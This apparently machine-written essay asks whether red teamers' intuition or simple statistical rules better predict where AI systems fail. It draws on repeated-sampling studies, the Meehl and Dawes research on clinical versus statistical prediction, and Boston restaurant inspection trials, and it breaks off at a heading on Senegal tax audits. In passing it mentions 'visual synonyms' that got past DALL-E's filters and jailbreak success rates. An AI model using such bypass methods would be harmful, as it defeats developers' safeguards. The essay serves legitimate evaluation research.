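# Red teamers' intuitions and simple statistical predictors: which better locates the failures of AI systems

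## What it means to guess where an AI system will fail

AI red teaming is deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly, to find its failures before others do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often with the developer's cooperation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on its scope, structure and assessment criteria.

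Every red team has a fixed number of tests and far more things it could test. A chatbot, for example, accepts any text. The team therefore has to choose what to test, and each choice is a guess about a failure location, meaning an input, task, topic or category of behaviour in which the system fails. An experienced tester can make that guess from intuition, and a simple statistical rule can make it from the record of earlier failures. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long asked whether intuition or statistical rules predict better, but the question is fairly new for AI.

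### More places than tests

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", meaning all the ways it could do harm. No budget is large enough to achieve this fully. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, compares two ways to use 50 hours of testers' time. Fifty people can spend an hour each across many kinds of attack, or five experts can spend ten hours each on a single kind. The broad plan represents the range of possible attacks better, while the deep one produces attacks hard enough to separate strong systems from very strong ones. Neither plan is better overall, so whoever designs the test has to choose between them.

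The cost of machine time also limits testing, especially of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps. Running one agent once through eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) costs a median of about $800 in fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over one of the more expensive benchmarks at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it priced. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would have cost roughly $320,000.

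Large companies can spend much more, but they still have to choose where to look. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many forbidden requests) in GPT-5.6. It also used human testers and planned to keep searching after release.

### Why one run is rarely enough

Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, give each prompt its own probability p that a single response fails. The chance that N independent runs show no failure is (1 − p)^N. For a prompt that fails one time in a hundred, five runs miss the failure 95% of the time, and even 150 runs miss it 22% of the time.

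One study ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In five runs, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. In a separate set of 150 runs, 1,554 did. The share of all responses that were unsafe was nearly the same in both sets, at 7.50% and 7.54%. The five runs therefore estimated the average accurately but missed about half of the prompts that produced unsafe responses in the larger set. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe response in the five runs, 790 were hidden failures, meaning that they produced one only when run more times.

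Much stronger models have the same problem, but less severely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four near-identical prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right on four runs each. Across the 18 models, about half of this kind of shortfall came from prompts that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others.

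Agents' results vary more from run to run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, repeated each task five times under identical conditions with five agent configurations. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks had results in more than one band (pass, partial or fail). In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), variation between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between configurations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for the tendency to succeed or fail the same way on repeated attempts at one task.

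Because a model's answers can vary between runs, predicting that a prompt will fail means little without stating in how many runs. This randomness also limits how accurate any prediction can be. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, and their scores differed more between questions. A good ranking of questions by likelihood of failure is useful for this kind of task. When a model is equally inconsistent on every question, neither an experienced red teamer nor a statistical predictor can identify which single run will fail.

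### Ranking, inventing and eliciting

Finding failures takes at least three talents, though people often speak of it as one. *Ranking* means ordering a given list of places by how likely the system is to fail there. *Inventing* means thinking of a place that nobody had put on the list. *Eliciting* means making the system fail at a chosen place.

Two cases in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) show the difference between inventing and eliciting. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. The paper gives this as an example of discovering a new risk, and it is a good example of inventing. With the image generator DALL-E, everyone already knew to look for sexual content. The testers contributed a category of "visual synonyms" that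 got past the filters, which is an example of eliciting.

Designers of automated red teaming make a similar distinction. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) splits the task into generating varied attack goals and then generating attacks that achieve them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also separate an attack's goal from its method. They found that some apparent skill at eliciting failures may just be persistence. They sent each of 160 unaltered "harmful" prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one response that counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

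Ranking possible failures is the only task on which a simple statistical predictor can be compared directly with a tester. A past failure rate requires earlier results, and a similarity score requires a candidate to score. Neither would have put voice imitation on the list, and neither writes an attack. (Automated attack generators do invent candidates and elicit failures, but they are far from simple rules.) A tester who ranks failures less accurately than a formula may therefore still be useful for inventing candidates. A long list of spectacular finds is also little evidence of skill at ranking, because it leaves out the places where the tester looked and found nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which is valuable but doesn't measure how well anyone guessed.

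### Three simple predictors

A simple statistical predictor is a fixed rule that uses few inputs to rank places to test and always gives the same ranking for the same data.

The simplest statistical predictor is the past failure rate by category. Testers calculate how often the system has failed in each category and test the worst one first. In the results of Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 83.3% of the families on mathematics and algorithms without an error, but only 62.4% of those on vision. Of these two categories, testers using this predictor would test vision first.

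Similarity to known failures is a finer-grained predictor. A program turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The rule then ranks candidate prompts by closeness to those that have already caused failures. Broadwater and Broadwater tried two versions, one using the average similarity to the five closest known failures and the other using the share of failures among the 20 nearest neighbours.

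Logistic regression combines several inputs into a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are features of the candidate, such as its length, its category's past failure rate or its similarity to a known failure. The b's are weights, which a computer fits to earlier results. With three or four features, this is a simple rule. Broadwater and Broadwater used more than a thousand, so their rule is only loosely simple.

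Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicts its failure on near-identical prompts in the same family, which is a reason to be careful about predicting failures from similarity. When one of the top 12 models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed only one of the four. This may be partly because they kept only variants that at least one of seven models had already failed, which probably reduced the differences that a similarity rule needs. They also found that different models tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Other models' failures on a prompt may therefore predict a model's failure on it better than that model's own failures on similar prompts.

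### Scoring a guess

Suppose a team has N = 200 candidate prompts, of which F = 20 would fail if tested. A tester picks n = 20 of the candidates to run, and h = 6 of those fail.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | F / N | 20 / 200 = 10% |
| Hit rate | h / n | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Lift | (h / n) ÷ (F / N) | 30% ÷ 10% = 3 |
| Recall at a budget of n | h / F | 6 / 20 = 30% |
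| Brier score | average of (p − y)² over all N candidates | 0.086 |
| AUROC | (correctly ordered pairs + half the tied pairs) ÷ (F × (N − F)) | 0.61 |

Lift compares the tester's 6 failures with the 2 that picking at random would find on average, which gives a lift of 3. Recall is less flattering, because the tester missed 14 of the 20 failures. (Hit rate and recall are both 30% only because the tester picked as many prompts as there are failures.) Recall equals lift times the share of candidates tested, here 3 × 10%. The highest possible lift in this example is 10, which a tester would reach if every prompt they picked produced a failure.

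The Brier score needs probabilities rather than picks. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the candidate fails and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose the tester gives each pick a 30% chance of failure and every other prompt 7.8%. If those are exactly the rates at which the two groups fail, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and they score 0.086. Someone who knew only the base rate and gave every prompt 10% would score 0.090. A threefold lift barely changes the score when failures are rare, so the Brier score is a poor way to choose between two people deciding where to test. It is more useful when someone has to act on the probability itself.

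AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure above a random non-failure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The example has 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. The tester supplied only a set of picks, so most pairs are ties, and the result is 0.61. A full ranking with the same 20 prompts on top could score higher or lower. AUROC also gives credit for correctly ordering prompts at the bottom of the list, which nobody will test. For a team with a fixed budget, lift and recall at that budget are more useful measures.

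Picking 20 prompts at random would turn up six or more failures less than once in a hundred tries, so this tester almost certainly has some skill at predicting failures. If a formula found eight on the same list, its lift would be 4 against the tester's 3, but with so few failures, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Telling two decent guessers apart therefore takes many lists, or long ones.

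### What a fair comparison needs

The tester and the formula must choose from the same candidates, because otherwise a difference in their results can come from the lists rather than from how well each predicts failures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included some that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Anyone choosing from a list with many such prompts will appear to be good at finding failures.

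The red teamer and the formula also need the same information. A tester who spent last month attacking the previous version of a model has information that a formula lacks if it wasn't given those results. A formula can just as easily have the advantage, because it will look more accurate than it is if the results it was fitted on include the answers. Broadwater and Broadwater guarded against this by fitting their rules only on the five-run results and never scoring a prompt with a rule fitted on another prompt in the same intent group.

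The same budget means the same number of picks and the same effort on each. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt that produces a failure 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. If the tester works on each pick for an afternoon while the formula's picks get one run each, the comparison measures persistence and skill at eliciting failures as well as ranking. The grader, whether human or automated, should also make the same errors on both sets of responses. In one example from the same paper, two systems each fail half the time and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports failure rates of 46% and 60% because its mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between them.

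Finally, someone has to test a random sample of the candidates, which is the condition that ordinary red teaming most often lacks. A team that runs only the prompts its testers chose learns only the hit rate. It cannot calculate lift without a base rate, or recall without an estimate of the failures it missed. A random sample supplies both, and it shows whether the expert and the formula each do better than random selection.

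Broadwater and Broadwater come close to this design. They ran every candidate 150 times, so they knew the base rate among the prompts that had looked clean (16.0% for Qwen), and they used each rule to select a tenth of those prompts. The top tenth from their most accurate model, a machine-learning method more complex than any of the three simple predictors, contained 201 failures in 493 prompts, a lift of 2.54 and a recall of 25.4%. Average similarity to the five closest known failures, a much simpler rule, reached a lift of 2.40. However, they did not compare these rules with human judgment. There appears to be no published study that scored professional red teamers and a simple predictor on how they ranked the same candidates, so most of the evidence on which better locates failures is indirect.

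## Expert judgment against formulas in medicine and psychology

Medicine and psychology have produced the largest body of direct comparisons between experts and formulas, going back about a century. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the question in its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished the kind of information used in a prediction from the method of combining it. In clinical judgment, a person combines the information in their head, without an explicit rule. In mechanical prediction (also called actuarial prediction), an explicit rule combines it and always gives the same answer for the same information. Either method can use test scores, interview notes and a doctor's impressions.

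Meehl also limited his question to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as reoffending or not, where the person and the rule had the same data (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. His question therefore resembles ranking a list of possible failures, but not thinking of new ones.

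### The studies Meehl reviewed

The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected 21 facts about each of 1,000 men who came up for parole in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added them up. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favour reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

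Two prison psychiatrists also predicted how men would do on parole. They were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure. Accounts differ on how accurate Burgess's score was at the same task. The extracts from Meehl's book in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* give 76% for successes and 69% for failures, while Recht, using a cutoff of ten points, gives 86% and 51%. Either way, the score predicted failures at least as well as the better psychiatrist. It also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists could leave out those they were unsure about. But Burgess tested the score on men whose outcomes he already knew, which may have made it look more accurate than it was.

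In another study, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared how well a clerk and experienced counsellors predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. The clerk put two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude test score, into an equation fitted to earlier students. The counsellors had those two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form, another interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, against 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The differences were not statistically significant, so the clerk did about as well as the counsellors with far less information.

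Meehl reviewed 16 to 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later reclassified the exception as a tie.

Meehl drew cautious conclusions from this because almost all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were. He also doubted that choosing the best clinician would change the result much. In a passage that Pollock reproduces, he warned that the best clinician in a study may be "merely the momentarily luckiest fellow" among roughly equal guessers. A red teamer who comes top in a single exercise may likewise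 just have been lucky.

### The meta-analysis of 136 studies

Far more studies existed by the time Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 of them. Each study had to predict something about human health or behaviour and report the accuracy of both a clinical and a mechanical prediction. Where a study offered a choice, the meta-analysis compared the best clinician with a cross-validated formula, meaning one tested on cases not used to fit it. This favoured the clinicians, because the best one may have scored well partly by luck, and the formula's accuracy was not inflated by testing it on the cases it was fitted to.

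Studies report accuracy in different units, so Grove and colleagues converted the results to a common scale before subtracting the clinician's accuracy from the formula's. Where a study reported the share of correct predictions, p, the difference was:

d = arcsin √p(formula) − arcsin √p(clinician)

They converted correlations in a similar way and counted a difference of at least 0.1 in either direction as substantial. A formula that is right 60% of the time just reaches that threshold against a clinician who is right 50% of the time. When both are highly accurate, a smaller gap is enough, such as 92% against 85%.

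By this standard, the formula was substantially more accurate in 63 studies (46%) and the clinician in 8 (6%), while the other 65 (48%) were roughly tied. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In other versions of the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The meta-analysis shows that a formula is seldom much less accurate than an expert, but with nearly half the studies tied, it does not show that a formula is usually much more accurate. Formulas are also usually cheaper.

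The advantage of formulas held across different tasks, kinds of data and types of judge. It also held regardless of the judges' experience, which counts against the idea that a sufficiently experienced tester will outdo a formula at ranking.

Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when their information included a clinical interview. This is probably because clinicians give too much weight to the vivid details that interviews supply, although the meta-analysis did not test this directly. A red teamer's long conversation with a chatbot is a little like an interview, so testers have reason to be wary of the impressions they form in one.

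A later meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, had similar results. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of the 48 predictions it covered, the two were comparable in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

### Why formulas combine information better

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom eventually died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a regression using the features they had recorded did predict survival.

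In a similar case that Meehl reported, skilled readers of interview records rated several specific factors, and a crude index of their ratings correlated 0.52 with later outcomes in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted the outcomes directly from the same interviews, their predictions were worthless, and they did not agree with one another.

Inconsistency is part of the problem. A person may judge the same case differently on different days, or after seeing a different case just before it, and a formula does not. Recht uses a standard argument from decision theory to show why this matters so much. Suppose the only information about each case is a set of recorded features, x, and the outcome is either 1 or 0. Someone scores each prediction p against the outcome y with a function S(p, y) and averages the scores over all N cases. Cases with the same features are indistinguishable, so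 a rule has to treat them alike, and the average splits into groups:

average score = (1/N) × Σₓ nₓ [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

Here nₓ is the number of cases with features x, qₓ is the share of them with outcome 1, and pₓ is the prediction for that group. The best prediction for each group depends only on qₓ. If the score is the share of correct predictions, the best policy is to predict the group's more common outcome every time. In a group of prompts where 70% fail, always predicting failure is right 70% of the time. Someone who predicts failure for 70% of the prompts, but cannot tell which ones will fail, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

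Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to score predictions by averages. He needs the "almost" because the argument makes the large assumptions that the future resembles the past, that there are enough past cases to estimate the frequencies, and that the person knows nothing useful that the features leave out. Recht's argument makes Meehl's result less surprising but hardly less useful, since a red team that wants to find as many failures as possible with 200 tests does care about the average.

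People also struggle to weigh each piece of information sensibly. A memorable example can outweigh better evidence, and Dawes cites research in which single instances often influenced people more than statistics drawn from many. Even without such examples, few people know how strongly a given test score or grade predicts anything.

### Adding up a few good cues

Dawes showed that it is often unnecessary to have a computer find the best weights, as in the logistic regression described earlier. An "improper" linear model uses weights that nobody has optimised, and the simplest version gives every cue the same weight.

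One of his examples concerns two applicants to graduate school. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test, and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3. The other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be meaningless, because the GRE would swamp the grades. Dawes puts each measure on a common scale according to how much it varies. A simpler version uses the ranges he gives for realistic applicants, 500 to 800 for the GRE and 3.0 to 4.0 for grades:

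score = (GRE − 500) / 300 + (grade average − 3.0) / 1.0

The applicant with the higher GRE gets 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13, and the one with the higher grades gets 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, so the rule ranks the second applicant higher. Counting the GRE twice would reverse the order, at 1.97 against 1.90. Exact weights can change the order of applicants with similar scores, but they have little effect on the overall ranking of a long list. If two cues are uncorrelated, a score that counts one of them double still has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the other double.

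Dawes tested an equally weighted sum of GRE scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the previous college on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. The comparison is limited because only 23 of the students had committee ratings on a usable scale. The committee had also admitted everyone in the sample, which narrows the range of its ratings and probably lowers their correlation with later success.

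### When a model of the judge is better than the judge

A formula that copies an expert can even outperform the expert. The researcher asks the expert to judge many cases, fits a linear formula that predicts those judgments from the cues, and uses the formula in place of the expert. The formula is never fitted to real outcomes. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, a word that has a different meaning in statistics.

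In one study, 29 clinical psychologists used personality questionnaire results to predict whether patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of them, a statistical model of their own judgments was more accurate than they were. The usual explanation is that the model applies the expert's general policy without the expert's inconsistency.

Dawes compiled five studies that allow a fuller comparison. The numbers are correlations between predictions and outcomes. For the random weights, he and a colleague gave each cue's weight the correct sign and a random size, repeating this 10,000 times per study.

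| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
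| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as models of the judges, which is evidence against the idea that these models capture an expert's subtle sense of how much each cue matters. The judges mainly contributed knowledge of whether a higher value on each cue predicted a higher or lower outcome.

According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to be worth using, and the results in the table roughly support this. The study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients and 11 cues, about 78 patients per cue, and fitted weights did best. The studies of student grades had 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students per cue, and equal weights did better. A red team with 50 test results and five features has only 10 results per feature, so it would probably be wise to put the features on a common scale and add them up.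 An experienced tester could choose the features and judge whether each one makes failure more or less likely, and a spreadsheet could calculate the scores.

In one well-known apparent exception to bootstrapping, bank loan officers who used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt were right 74% of the time, while the models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Another researcher then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models outperformed the officers they copied. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time.

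### Broken legs and other objections

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for the expert. Suppose an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to almost zero, while the table will still give 90%. Experts can notice rare, decisive facts that nobody thought to include in a formula. Similarly, a red teamer may know that the developer replaced a safety filter yesterday, which may make last month's failure rates useless.

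Meehl accepted that experts can do this, but replied that someone should still count how often they are right when they depart from the formula. One study in his review did something close to this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students, and eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than a two-variable equation. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction and could adjust it, the result tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, although the evidence for this was borderline. They seem to have seen more exceptions to the equation than there were.

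The psychologist Robert Holt made a different objection in 1970. He criticised details of several of the studies and suggested that prediction may not be very important to clinical judgment, compared with understanding the patient. Dawes replied that understanding something should bring at least some ability to predict it. This seems right, but Holt's point is stronger in AI testing. A tester who works out why a model fails may help the developer fix a whole class of failures, and a score for ranking doesn't measure that benefit.

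The most serious evidence against a general advantage for formulas comes from medical diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and throat infections. Each study tested doctors and a statistical rule on the same patients, and the rule had been developed on other patients. They concluded that the rules were "rarely superior to clinical judgment".

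The review used two measures: the share of patients cleared of the disease, and the share of those cleared who actually had it. In 41 comparisons, the doctors worked without the rule's result. The doctors did better on at least one measure and worse on neither in 14 of these, and the rule did so in 7. Another 16 were ties on both measures, and in the remaining 4 the doctors did better on one measure and the rule on the other. Experts did much better here than in the meta-analysis of 136 studies, but the review counted a comparison as a tie whenever the difference was not statistically significant, which is common in small studies.

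Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 underlying studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some of the possible biases probably favoured the rules, because researchers may have known the diagnosis when they applied a rule to old records. Others probably favoured the doctors. In some studies of ankles and throats, doctors would have known that every patient was going to have an X-ray or a swab anyway, which makes it easier to judge that a patient has no fracture or infection. In a separate randomised trial of a rule for ankle injuries, 99.6% of patients had X-rays when emergency doctors decided for themselves, against 79% when they applied the rule.

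Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences reflect different thresholds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blood clot. A rule sends 400 of the 1,000 for a scan and catches 98 clots, while a doctor sends 250 and catches 94. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. This problem disappears when a tester and a formula make the same number of picks.

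Many of the doctors also filled in a structured form as they examined each patient, which may have made their judgments more accurate. Red teams that prefer to keep relying on people might get an easy improvement by having testers record the same few features of every candidate before judging any of them.

### What may not transfer to AI testing

Grove and colleagues excluded non-human outcomes, so their 136 studies provide no direct evidence about machine failures. People have a lifetime of practice at predicting other people, and some of it may not apply to a language model. Trials that use inspectors and formulas to choose which premises to check are closer to a red team's problem.

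The clinicians also had a list of cases to judge, so the studies provide no evidence about thinking of possible failures. Dawes said explicitly that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding "what to look for". In AI testing, that includes choosing the prompts to judge and the features a formula should use.

Formulas also depend on the future resembling the past. High school rank probably predicts college grades about as well one year as the next. But AI developers train new versions and repair the failures that testers report, so a category with many past failures may be among the safest after an update. A rule with equal weights may lose less accuracy from such changes than one with finely fitted weights, since it uses only whether each cue raises or lowers the predicted risk, but a patch can change that too.

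Averages may also be the wrong score, because a red team might rather find one working method of bypassing every safeguard than ten rude answers. It can give severe failures more weight when it scores the predictions, but it has to choose the weights before seeing the results, and it may have very few severe failures to fit a formula to.

AI testing favours formulas more than psychology did, because a tester can run the same prompt through a model hundreds of times, while a student earns first-year grades only once. Broadwater and Broadwater's five-run test alone produced 28,470 responses, far more data than most of the psychologists had. With that much data, fitting the weights is more likely to be worth the effort.

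Testers can also influence the outcomes they predict. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets small tips. A red teamer who expects a model to fail on medical questions may likewise try harder on those, find more failures and feel vindicated. Dawes suggested that clinicians keep careful records of their predictions so that they could not forget their misses. Red teamers could similarly record their ranking of the candidates before testing any, then spend the same effort on each.

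## Field trials of choosing what to inspect

Health and tax inspectors have much the same problem as red teamers. They can visit only a few of many sites, and they can find faults only by visiting. In two field trials, inspectors chose some of the sites and a formula chose the others. Inspections found more faults at the formula's sites in Boston, but more at the inspectors' sites in Senegal. Software engineers have also tried using formulas to predict which files contain bugs.

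### Restaurants in Boston

Boston's 20 to 30 restaurant inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year, but they reached only 40% of them. They gave a restaurant one point for each minor violation, such as a building defect, two for each critical violation, such as fruit flies, and five for each violation that risked food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration.

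*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) compares three rankings of restaurants that the city tried for eight weeks in early 2016. In the first, inspectors listed restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The second used each restaurant's average number of violations at past inspections, the simplest form of past failure rate. The third and most complex used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, and drew on inspection history plus reviews, ratings and other details from Yelp. This model had been among the winners of a public contest with over 700 entrants.

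The city combined the top restaurants from all three lists, shuffled them and asked inspectors to work down the combined list. It told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms. The main analysis covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Inspected | Share inspected | Average points found |
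|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or three methods | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by the simple average scored 4.9 points more than those picked only by the inspectors, or about one extra violation of the most serious kind. The complex algorithm added almost nothing to that. But each group had so few restaurants that the true difference between the two algorithms could plausibly be about four points in either direction, so the pilot does not settle whether the Yelp data helped. It is much better evidence that the simple average of past results beat the inspectors' own lists.

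An earlier analysis, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), counted a restaurant once for every list it appeared on and estimated both algorithms' advantage at around 50%. It also found that the algorithms were more likely to pick restaurants with ethnic cuisine. A city might reasonably object to that even if the predictions were accurate.

### What inspectors did with the ranking

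The inspectors could ignore the list, and often did. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, but fewer than 30% of those that only an algorithm had ranked highly. Nearly every inspector showed this preference.

The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how many more points inspectors could have found. They found an average of 9.2 points per visit. They would have found about 10.3 if they had visited every group at the same rate, and about 13 if they had dropped the restaurants that only they had picked. This assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited in the same group. Following the mixed list faithfully would therefore have captured less than a third of the possible gain, and the rest would have required the city to drop the inspectors' own picks.

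Overriding a ranking can be sensible, because a city has goals besides finding the most violations. When the city asked inspectors why they had done so, they most often cited distance, but an algorithm-ranked restaurant was often closer than the one they went to next. The restaurants they preferred were not significantly more overdue for a visit and did not have more of the serious violations. It had been 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple average's picks and 153 for the complex algorithm's. In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other goals, "without improving outcomes".

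The inspectors may have trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected more trouble from chains, seafood restaurants, cheaper places and older businesses. The restaurants that only the inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple average's picks and 1.7 for the complex algorithm's. Most of the other differences were small, so this explanation is plausible but not well established.

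Two features of the pilot may have made the inspectors look worse than they were. First, they ranked restaurants by the order in which they planned to visit, which isn't quite a prediction of violations, although the city did train them to put the riskiest first. Second, nobody checked the restaurants that inspectors skipped. If inspectors could tell which of the algorithms' picks were clean and skipped those, the algorithms' averages are too high. Glaeser and colleagues checked for this by comparing list positions. The visited restaurants from the algorithms' lists were, if anything, slightly lower on those lists than the inspectors' own picks were on theirs. That is reassuring about the rankings, but it doesn't rule out that inspectors knew something about a restaurant that its position did not reflect.

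The violation counts are also noisy. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. Some inspectors are stricter than others, so a restaurant's bad record may partly reflect who inspected it. A red team's past failure rates have the same weakness if one category had a stricter grader than the rest.

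### Who gets the last word

Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then returned to its old system, which used only complaints and the number of inspections each restaurant was due. Other cities have also struggled to use targeting. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 29 inspection departments, three-quarters of which were behind on their targets. Seven used some kind of data-driven ranking, and all 29 let inspectors decide what to visit. In one department that supplied algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them, and only four looked at them every week.

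Managers gave plausible reasons for this. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier, and probably less careful, as the season approaches, and that software might not account for this. This is a mild version of Meehl's broken-leg case. A formula can include the baseball calendar, but only if someone thinks to add it.

Government Technology's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* proposes a compromise called "documented exceptions", in which inspectors can depart from the ranking but must record when they do. A department could then count how often the exceptions proved right, as Meehl wanted clinicians to do when they overruled a formula. It would also need to visit some of the sites its inspectors had removed from the list, or it would learn only about the exceptions that added a visit.

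### Tax audits in Senegal

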